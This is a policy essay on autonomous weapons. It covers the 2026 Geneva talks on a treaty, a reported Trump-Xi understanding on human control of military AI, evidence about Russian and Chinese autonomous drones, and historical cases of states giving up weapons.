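Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", meaning that each country would like everyone to behave responsibly but fears being the only one that does. He may be right, and that fear is common among defence ministers, but it doesn't explain well why the United States and China refused to sign the declaration in Spain. The declaration was non-binding, so a country that signed it could have ignored it if a rival did, and signing would have created little military risk. Washington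 and Beijing may instead have worried that voluntary principles would harden into law, or wanted to avoid giving smaller states a say in their weapons programmes. A government that simply wanted the weapons would also have refused, without facing any dilemma.

### How the Geneva conference ended with a weaker mandate

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference every five years. Supporters of a treaty had good reason to be hopeful before the one in November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, 76 states had called for negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the convention, more than half of the convention's parties.

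The expert group had also finished its three-year task in September with a report that all its members accepted. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts. According to Human Rights Watch, these removed references to predictability, reliability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons, among others. Cutting the references to design and development brought the report closer to China's 2018 position, which would restrict use but not development.

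The conference opened with three proposed timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. The United States wanted five years for guidelines.

Talks stalled on the first day, Monday 16 November. Russia refused to adopt the agenda because it objected to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, taking part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. IBTimes UK, citing the German news agency DPA, reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end and that no other state supported this demand. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism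 of its weapons in Ukraine.

The rest of the week was mostly a fight over a single sentence, which set out what the expert group would do next. The most detailed account is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him outside the closed sessions. But the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed to reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The sentence changed roughly as follows:

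| When | What the group would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or merely "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or merely an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
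| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

According to Løvold, the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the text during the week, but Russia made the last objections, to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

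Under the resulting two-year mandate, the experts are to develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Their previous mandate was only to develop "a set of elements of an instrument", so the new one is a small step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less positively, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Any party can still veto whatever the experts produce.

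Russia stood alone on the agenda to get this outcome, and it kept objecting after the majority had given up the promise of a treaty. A government that was merely indifferent to binding rules would probably have let the 2:00 version through, since it left the legal form open. Russia's conduct suggests that it strongly wants to avoid limits, though perhaps only while the war in Ukraine lasts.

The consensus rule makes it harder to tell where the other governments stand. One firm objection is enough to stop a treaty, so any state that dislikes the idea can stay quiet and let Russia take the blame. The United States, however, openly voted against negotiations in October.

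China's position is the hardest to assess. It has said since 2018 that it is ready to negotiate a ban on use, but it abstained in October when most of the world voted for negotiations. In The Straits Times, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described its stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The abstention does not quite contradict the offer, because the resolution was aimed at wider rules than China's definition would allow. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text and does not mention China. As long as those two countries are certain to object, China can offer to negotiate without saying which of its weapons a treaty would affect.

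### Where Britain, France and Germany stand

The large European military powers have different positions on a treaty. In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper to the CCW on behalf of 44 states, including France and Germany but not Britain. It put forward a joint statement from September 2025, in which the signatories said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. Article 36, a British campaign group, complained that Britain had not joined the statement either, although Britain repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum.

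In its paper for the same meeting, the United Kingdom (2025) called the discussions "constructive and detailed". It co-sponsored the draft articles that the United States also backed. In 2025, Britain wanted the talks to continue, but was closer to the United States than to France or Germany on what they should lead to.

At the conference, at least 50 countries, including France and Germany, wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, according to an NPR count cited by IBTimes UK. France also reportedly sought a compromise with both binding and non-binding provisions (Head Topics, *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*). This was close to one of the versions the majority offered on the last night, before Russia rejected an even weaker text.

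Supporting a treaty does not necessarily require France and Germany to give up much either, because both narrowly define the weapons they reject. They would face a harder choice if the treaty used the expert group's broad description and restricted most of the weapons it covers.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The same week, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 20 November, the day after the summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times published the Reuters story as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

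Bessent's sentence gives two different rules, one requiring people to take part in any military decision and the other only in major actions. Under the broader rule, neither country could let a ship's gun fire by itself at incoming missiles. The narrower rule would allow almost everything that armies now want to automate. Later in the interview Bessent gave the narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

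If a general ordered an attack with a thousand copies of the drone imagined above, it would satisfy the narrow version because a person launched the operation, even though software then chose each person who died. An attack by a single drone would probably not count as a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, and could describe an officer who approves each attack, watches a screen, or signed a plan the week before. Bessent also did not say who decides what is major. A strike on one warship is a small action compared with a large war, but it could start such a war during a tense week around Taiwan.

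The wording in circulation is Bessent's paraphrase, and the Reuters report quotes no Chinese official or agreed text. After the Biden-Xi statement of 2024, by contrast, both governments published matching accounts. Without a matching Chinese text, it is uncertain whether Xi accepted a rule about all military decisions, a rule about major operations, or something vaguer that Bessent made more precise on television.

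Even on the broadest plausible reading of the understanding, neither government seems to have given up a weapon. American rules already require commanders to exercise judgment over the use of force, and China has said that acceptable autonomous weapons stay under human control. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for leadership in AI. Until one of the governments publishes a text or changes a weapon because of the understanding, there is little reason to think it demands much of either.

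Another agreement between China and the United States may prove more useful. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said at the same time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year.

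An incident channel doesn't limit any weapon, but it could help prevent accidental escalation. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship by mistake, American officials could tell China before it retaliated. To do so, they would have to admit a failure to their main rival while the facts were still unclear, which neither government has had to do when signing a declaration. The Chinese account of the summit was one page long and gave few details, and neither government has yet shown that it would use the channel in a crisis.

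## What China and Russia are building

Most of what outsiders know about Russian autonomous weapons comes from wreckage, such as drones that have crashed in Ukraine. China has not fought a major war since 1979 and leaves almost none, so researchers study its tenders, patents, parades and military journals instead. The evidence about Russia is therefore much stronger, although most of it reaches outsiders through Ukrainians.

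### What a computer in a crashed drone can do

Many newer Russian drones carry a video camera and a small computer. The computer is often a Jetson Orin, which the American company Nvidia makes for robots and which costs a few hundred dollars. Engineers can give these parts very different jobs:

- *Navigation.* The computer compares the camera's view of the ground with stored pictures of the route, so the drone can find its way when the enemy jams satellite signals. Tomahawk missiles did this in the 1980s.
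- *Lock-on.* An operator picks a target on the video feed, and the computer steers the drone into it even if the radio link fails.
- *Target selection.* The computer searches for objects of a type that its designers trained it to recognise, and attacks one that nobody has pointed out.

A drone is an autonomous weapon only if it selects its own targets, and finding an Nvidia Jetson computer in one does not show whether the computer was used for that. In August 2026 Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found a Jetson in Russia's new S-71 cruise missile, but wrote in *War&Sanctions* (2026) only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI.

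Some of the newest Russian drones use image matching only to stay on course. The jet-powered Geran-4 has a unit called Susanin that compares camera images with stored ones to follow a route, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs*. In November, UNN's *The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine revealed the specifications of a new modification* reported that Ukrainian specialists had found the same unit, running on a cheap Chinese hobby computer, in a Geran-5 that had landed almost undamaged.

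### The V2U

The V2U is the best-documented Russian weapon that seems to choose its own targets. It is a loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence called the drone's ability to search for and select targets by itself its "key feature" (Hubina 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, in the trade magazine Calibre Defence, suggested that there was "likely a lot of nuance" in this assessment, since the hardware could do this only with well-trained software.

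At that time an operator could also fly the V2U by hand. The drone sent its video using a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile phone company, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. The drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The lack of a communication link is the strongest evidence that the V2U became an autonomous weapon, because nobody can approve an attack or call one off without a link, and this evidence does not depend on anyone's reading of the software.

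CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a free program that draws boxes around objects in each video frame and gives each box a label, such as "vehicle", and a score for how likely the label is to be right. Somebody then has to write a rule about which labels to attack and how high the score must be. But CSIS also describes the drone as recognising things by contrast, shape and motion instead of by class, which fits badly with YOLOv5. A drone that attacks whatever stands out, without classifying it, cannot tell an ambulance from an army lorry.

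According to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones made the decision themselves. They may have, but drones of that period probably still had modems, so an operator could have redirected them. CSIS also infers that the drones may recognise one another by marks painted on their wings.

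Other reports of V2U attacks are weaker evidence than they appear. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describes an attack on a market that injured people, but it is an entry in a database of news stories, many of which probably rely on the same Ukrainian officials.

In a V2U attack, a person chooses the area, loads the pictures of the terrain and decides which kinds of object the software should look for. But nobody chooses the particular lorry or person that the drone hits, which makes the V2U an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

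### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The drones were Molniyas, cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, they flew in a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas, and sent no radio signals. Ukrainian experts could read the recognition code on one drone's computer because the Russians had not encrypted it, according to both Meduza and Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026).

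It is doubtful that the drone was fully autonomous or chose its own target, though many headlines said so. By the investigators' account, an operator sent it to a particular petrol station, and the software then looked for propane tanks to hit. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably call that a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the station and the machine chose only which part of it to strike. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to fly around a building and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The three deaths resulted from a person's decision to attack a petrol station in a city and from the drone's poor flying.

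Reporters checked part of the Ukrainian account by photographing the computers in two other drones, which Nvidia confirmed were Jetson Orins. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people did not appear in the article, and the claim about the code's purpose relies solely on Ukrainian experts.

### Lancets and Shaheds

The Lancet, a loitering munition that costs about $50,000, seems to be less autonomous than its manufacturer suggests. ZALA Aero advertises better target recognition and has credited it with hitting fast naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked as if a person were steering. Normally a reconnaissance drone finds the target, an operator on the ground selects it, and the Lancet receives the coordinates and an image. One Lancet operator said that in the final approach he could switch on a feature called "Ira",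 which "takes over and does the job". Because this feature locks on to a target that a person has selected, the Lancet is still a semi-autonomous weapon.

Russia builds long-range Shahed drones under the name Geran and mostly programs their routes in advance. In 2025 Ukrainian examiners found an Nvidia Jetson computer in a new version. They concluded that it compared camera images with stored models "for additional guidance or automatic target selection", according to Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI*, but had not established which of the two it did. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, nobody had confirmed whether the drone used AI to dodge air defences.

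A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, was less careful. While complaining about how slowly Ukraine bought defences against the same drone, he called it a "digital predator" that identified targets by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. He may be right, but he had a reason to make the drone sound frightening.

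By June 2026 Russia had introduced the Geran Seeker, which can recognise targets and finish an attack if it loses contact with its operator, according to OECD's *Russian Military Deploys AI-Enabled Shahed Drones for Autonomous Attacks in Ukraine* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, thought at the time that both sides were still in early combat testing of software that picks the target and decides to attack. He expected it to spread to all strike drones of this kind (tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*).

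### Why Russia took out the modem

Russia has tried several ways to keep its drones working when Ukraine jams their radio links. A fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but it adds weight and limits range. Lock-on protects only the last part of the flight. Removing the link altogether leaves nothing to jam, but the software then has to find the target.

Distance is another reason. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study from November 2026, points out that attacking moving vehicles far behind the front requires a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relays, unless the drone can find the vehicles by itself. The study argues that if the drones are cheap and numerous enough, an error rate of 25% would not matter. That is true only if the attacker does not care what the other quarter hit. The V2U mostly flies over Ukrainian-held land,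 so its mistakes are much more likely to kill Ukrainians than Russians.

Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, as its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said, although the Ukrainian study contrasts Russia with a civilised world that keeps people in the loop. Russia and Ukraine, which has American support, have taken the same step under the same jamming. This suggests that the jamming explains Russia's step better than anything peculiar to Russian ethics or any reaction to American policy.

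Some Ukrainian specialists expect the change to be slower. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026), one said that operators would not disappear even in the medium term. A drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may develop a fault on the way and attack friendly troops. Russian commanders probably share this worry, at least about long-range drones.

The Russian government wants to make 130,000 large drones a year by 2030, and its draft AI law exempts defence. But the Molniya attack drone began in garages, where civilian engineers and volunteers built it for troops at the front, and the state paid for mass production only after it had worked. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model and 400 Lancets. Engineers who work this way respond to recent Ukrainian jamming, and US policy on autonomous weapons, such as Directive 3000.09, is unlikely to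 influence them.

They also do not need an American design to copy. CSIS examined 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and found that American firms had made 57% of the processors. Most of the components were ordinary commercial electronics. Nvidia denies selling the Jetson in Russia but says that resellers stock it widely. The Jetson in the S-71 missile dated from March 2025, long after Western sanctions began. A state that holds back from building a weapon therefore does little to keep its main parts from a rival.

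### Chinese swarms, aircraft and robots

China has displayed many military AI systems, but outsiders have seen few of them in use. In June 2017 the state-owned electronics group CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together, a few months after the Pentagon announced a flight of 103. In 2020 a CETC institute tested a lorry with 48 launch tubes for loitering munitions. In these tests China was copying something that the United States was building, not something the United States had given up.

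At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed ground robots, underwater drones and uncrewed combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Parades are a poor guide to what a weapon can do. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt promoted an uncrewed jet that would command ten small drones, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone ever fielded such a swarm. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The Chinese weapons may be better, but outside analysts have not been able to take one apart to check.

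Procurement documents are more useful, because an army that publishes a tender presumably wants what it describes. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese tenders, patents and research papers for a report that TechCentral republished in October 2025. Two dozen of the tenders and patents concerned drones that would recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. In November 2024 the army published a tender for robot dogs that could scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them, or whether many of the other products existed, but it noted that state media had published pictures of armed robot dogs in military drills.

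American reviewers would have no objection to much of this work. A patent from Beihang University, for example, describes using the Chinese language model DeepSeek to help a swarm respond to "low, slow, small" threats, meaning drones and light aircraft. American rules exempt many supervised defences against such threats from senior review. The Norinco P60 is a combat-support vehicle that drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

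*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the largest study so far. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, then read many of them in Chinese. Most were for small sums, with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the military was experimenting. Many were for software to sort intelligence, advise commanders or find American ships and submarines.

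One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over a distance of more than 320 kilometres. Such a system needs reliable data links, so the request was not for drones that cut contact, as later versions of the V2U do. The published description does not specify whether "control" means choosing each target or only sending the group to an area.

The study covers little about autonomous weapons. Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later research, found no requests for major weapons, and could not see classified documents. The army published these requests partly to attract companies that had not worked for it before. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned firms still led in military AI contracts, and secret work would probably go to them.

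Two of the researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, later used the documents to argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. A House committee was due to discuss bills on the subject that week. The researchers' evidence may be sound, but American readers seldom hear from anyone who benefits from calling Chinese military AI unimpressive. Nvidia is an exception because it wants to sell chips to China.

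### Chinese doubts about military AI

Chinese military writers are often more pessimistic than American ones about the Chinese army's AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 report by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles about AI in war. The writers complained of poor data, vulnerable networks, weak sensors and AI that commanders could not trust.

These articles show that Chinese experts see problems, but they are weaker evidence that China will hold back. Engineers who complain about bad data usually want better data, and perhaps more funding. If poor data keep China from fielding a weapon, that is not restraint. China's lack of recent combat makes its data problem worse. Russia can retrain its software every week on footage from the front, while China has to rely on exercises and simulations.

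Party control may be a deeper reason for China's caution. The Chinese armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and political officers share command with military ones. A weapon that picks its own targets takes decisions away from the people the party watches.

But distrust of officers could also push the leadership the other way. The army's own press has long criticised commanders who cannot judge a situation or make a decision without orders, and Probasco and colleagues found that the army sees AI advice as a way to make up for these weaknesses. A leadership that doubts its officers may prefer a machine that does what its programmers told it to do. The leadership probably wants software that advises senior commanders more than it wants drones that act by themselves, though this is a guess based on what the army has asked to buy.

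Others in China have been enthusiastic. In 2018 Zeng Yi, an executive at the arms company Norinco, predicted at a conference in Beijing that no people would fight on future battlefields and that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025. He had a commercial interest in promoting weapons. As far as outsiders can tell, lethal autonomous weapons were not common in the Chinese army by 2025.

### RAND's search for an exploitable weakness

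*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) examined whether ethical or cultural limits gave the United States, China or Russia a weakness that an opponent could exploit. The US Air Force paid for the study, which was carried out at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. The researchers interviewed 29 experts, surveyed about 2,500 Americans online, and read Chinese and Russian writing on military AI. They also checked classified sources to avoid mistakes about foreign programmes, but left the contents out of the report.

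Morgan and colleagues found no specific exploitable weakness in the United States, China or Russia. China and Russia did not seem to share American ethical concerns, but they probably did care about weapons that were unreliable, vulnerable to hacking or likely to escalate a war. Morgan and colleagues thought these worries might even be stronger there than in the United States, because both governments insist on central control. They advised the US Air Force to keep a person in the loop in most cases, but to be able to match a rival that began using fully autonomous weapons.

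Under that advice, the United States would be ready to respond to what a rival does, rather than act on a prediction that the rival will build the system anyway. This depends on good evidence about what the rival has done, which has been hard to get.

RAND's research is now very old, dating from October 2017 to September 2018. RAND judged that Russia was putting more effort into defences, planning tools, electronic warfare and disinformation than into robotics, but Russia's clearest advance since then has been in attack drones. If CSIS is right about the V2U, the condition for matching has been met. The argument about central control also looks weaker for small weapons, because a drone with a 3-kilogram warhead that goes astray over Ukraine does not threaten Putin's hold on his army, whereas a large uncrewed bomber might.

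Jamming has also given any army that insists on approving each attack something close to the weakness RAND was looking for. For the United States, that weakness would come more from how commanders prefer to fight than from any ethical limit in the directive.

### Counterparts to the weapons America gave up

The table compares weapons that the United States gave up or ruled out with what Russia and China are publicly known to have. Money, bad management or the end of the Cold War explains several of the American decisions better than restraint does.

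| Weapon and American decision | Russian or Chinese counterpart | Strength of the public evidence | Before or after the American decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions that search for vehicles (LOCAAS, lapsed by 2007) | Russia: V2U. China: swarm tests and tenders | Russia: fairly strong. China: weak | After |
| Munitions that hunt radars (Tacit Rainbow, cancelled 1990) | China: Harpy and a reported copy. Russia: Geran-2 with a radar seeker | China: strong. Russia: fair | After |
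| Missiles that search the sea for ships (TASM, withdrawn 1994) | Long-range anti-ship missiles, but no clear sign of as wide a search | Weak | Soviet missiles came before |
| Uncrewed combat jets (J-UCAS, scrapped 2006) | China: GJ-11. Russia: S-70 | Strong that they fly, none that they choose targets | After |
| Armed ground robots (SWORDS, sidelined 2007) | Russia: Uran-9. China: armed robot dogs | Strong that they exist, none that they choose targets | After |
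| Torpedo mines (CAPTOR, since retired) | PMK-2, in both navies | Strong | Before |
| Fully automatic nuclear retaliation (ruled out) | Russia: Perimeter, which has duty officers. China: none known | None for a version without people | Perimeter came before |

Evidence about Russia's radar-hunting drone changed within months. In March 2026, photographs appeared of a Shahed antenna that seemed to be for homing in on radars. UNN's *A Russian "Shahed" drone was found to contain a component* reports that specialists doubted this because the part came from an old friend-or-foe identification system and had no mechanism to point it. By August, Ukrainian intelligence had listed parts of a radar seeker that it said Russia had begun to install on the Geran-2.

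Russia's larger machines have performed badly. The Uran-9, a small remote-controlled tank, repeatedly lost contact with its operators when the army tested it in Syria in 2018. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 drones over Ukraine, apparently because the drone's operators had lost control of it. These failures give Russian commanders the same reasons to distrust robots that American soldiers had with SWORDS, but Russia has kept developing both the Uran-9 and the S-70.

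"After" appears in four of the seven rows, which seems to support the claim that rivals build what America gives up, but China's combat jet is weak evidence for it. The jet first flew in 2013, when the US Navy was flying the X-47B and had not yet settled for a tanker, so Chinese planners had good reason to think the Americans were still developing a combat drone of their own.

LOCAAS is the best test in the table, because fear of error clearly shaped that programme and Russia has since fielded a similar weapon. Russia took about 18 years to do so, and no comparable weapon seems to have entered Russian service in that time, although the idea was public and the United States had not fielded one. Russia might have started sooner if the Pentagon had bought LOCAAS. But it seems unlikely that either decision would have persuaded Russian engineers to keep a modem that Ukraine could jam.

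## What happened when states gave up other weapons

No one will know for years how China and Russia respond in the long run to American decisions about autonomous weapons. For some older weapons, rivals' responses are already known because leaders announced them, scientists defected, or the weapons appeared at arms fairs. Biological weapons are the strongest case for the claim that rivals would build a weapon anyway.

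### The American end to germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which had begun in 1943. Field trials in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons would work, but Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them. Germs act slowly and drift on the wind, and American nuclear weapons already gave enemies good reason not to launch a germ attack. Officials also worried that germ weapons would give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. The United States destroyed its stocks between 1970 and 1972, with American and foreign reporters watching, and kept only defensive research. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no routine inspections.

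The Soviet Union was then starting the largest germ weapons programme in history. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces an older Soviet programme to a secret decree of 1928. That programme made weapons from nine agents, including anthrax, plague and smallpox, but it had stalled by the late 1960s. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology had also not recovered from the influence of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the later programme, claimed that the military had considered closing the old one.

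Some time between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided to expand their biological weapons programme using the new techniques of genetic engineering. They hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. The scientists worked on plague resistant to common antibiotics and found a way to mass-produce the Marburg virus, which has no effective treatment and kills most people who catch it.

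Outsiders learned the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes internal documents that show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up as the United States and Britain protested. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but Russia has gone back to denying it under Vladimir Putin.

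### Why Moscow expanded its programme

The evidence on Soviet motives is thin. The documents remain secret, and Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg's history relies heavily on interviews with former scientists, none of whom had clearance to know how the leadership reached its decision. Biology never comes up in John Hines's interviews with Soviet officials, which provided a check on the story of Perimeter.

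In Zilinskas's account, Soviet politics mattered more than anything the Americans did in 1969. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up with the West. He supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military programme, needed to save it from colleagues who thought it useless. Both could argue that the Americans were about to use genetic engineering for weapons. The General Staff tended to copy new Western military technology anyway, and border fighting with China in 1969 gave it another enemy to plan for. Many of the scientists thought the weapons were meant for use against China.

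Nearly all these reasons would have applied even if Nixon had kept the American programme. The exception is surprise, which is easier to achieve against countries that have stopped working on such weapons. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners valued a weapon that their enemies did not know about and could not defend against, and might have used smallpox or plague on the survivors of a nuclear war. American openness also helped Soviet engineers a little. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design that Washington had declassified.

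Nobody knows whether the Soviet decision came weeks or years after Nixon's, so timing does not settle the matter. But a Soviet decree of August 1967 had already ordered more preparations, in response to what it called an extensive and successful American programme. Soviet leaders had also expanded their work in the late 1940s, partly because they learned of joint American, British and Canadian research. By 1969 the United States had been giving them reasons to want germ weapons for 26 years, and one announcement was unlikely to remove those reasons.

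### The American deception

Soviet officials may not have believed the announcement, partly because American intelligence had been lying to them. In the late 1960s it used double agents to suggest that the United States had a secret germ weapons programme. One of them was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the Americans had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake", but claim only that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief.

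That modest claim seems about right. Until November 1969 the United States did have a programme, so the false reports would have done most harm if Soviet officials still believed them after that. Some probably did. At compulsory briefings, KGB officers told Biopreparat scientists that the Americans were still making germ weapons. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false, and that military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats to win money for new weapons. The deception gave Smirnov a useful argument, but he would probably have found another.

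Openness did not work well either. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American germ warfare buildings that the government was turning into cancer laboratories. Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, complained that the visit had been superficial. Some Soviet officials thought the United States was still building germ weapons, so the case is an imperfect test of how Moscow would have responded to restraint it believed in. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov's ambitions suggest, however, that it would have responded in much the same way.

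Soviet cheating does not show that Nixon was wrong to give up biological weapons. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox, though vaccines might have, and the United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. The prediction that rivals would build the weapons anyway was correct in this case, but it was a poor reason for the United States to keep building them.

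### The nuclear-powered cruise missile

In the late 1950s the United States began Project Pluto to develop an engine, powered by an unshielded reactor, for a cruise missile that would fly low at about three times the speed of sound and drop hydrogen bombs. The engine ran for about five minutes on a test stand in Nevada in May 1964, but the Pentagon cancelled the project that July. Ballistic missiles could reach the Soviet Union faster, and nobody had a safe way to test a flying reactor. Officials also thought the missile was too provocative and feared that the Soviet Union would copy it, since the United States had no defence against such a weapon.

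Soviet engineers were then flying a small reactor aboard a bomber, but they are not known to have built such a missile. In a 2018 speech, Putin announced one, the Burevestnik, along with the Poseidon torpedo, and presented both as answers to American missile defences. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian test site killed at least five nuclear specialists, and American officials linked it to the missile. In October 2025 Russia said a Burevestnik had flown about 14,000 kilometres in some 15 hours.

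A rival did build the weapon half a century later, but because of a different American decision, the one in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. Moscow therefore did not rush to exploit the cancellation, but the cancellation may not have caused the delay, because Soviet planners could also see that ballistic missiles did the job better.

### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation, so it can kill tank crews with less blast damage to nearby towns. NATO wanted it because the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Europe. After protests in Europe, President Jimmy Carter deferred production in April 1978 and said that his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint. Later that month, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised not to produce neutron weapons unless the United States did. He subsequently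 told visiting American senators that the Soviet Union had already tested one.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list the neutron bomb as a successful case of unspoken cooperation, which is generous. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered production, and the United States built hundreds of the warheads but kept them at home. The Soviet Union is not known to have produced any in quantity, but a weapon for stopping massed tanks was much less useful to the side with more tanks. It kept deploying new medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, which it did want. Brezhnev's promise matched Carter's decision in words but required him to give up very little.

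### Blinding lasers and the withdrawals of 1991

In 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco was offering a portable laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs and advertising that it could injure eyes two to three kilometres away. Governments feared that such a weapon would leave thousands of veterans blind. That October the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Pentagon cancelled its own rifle-mounted laser.

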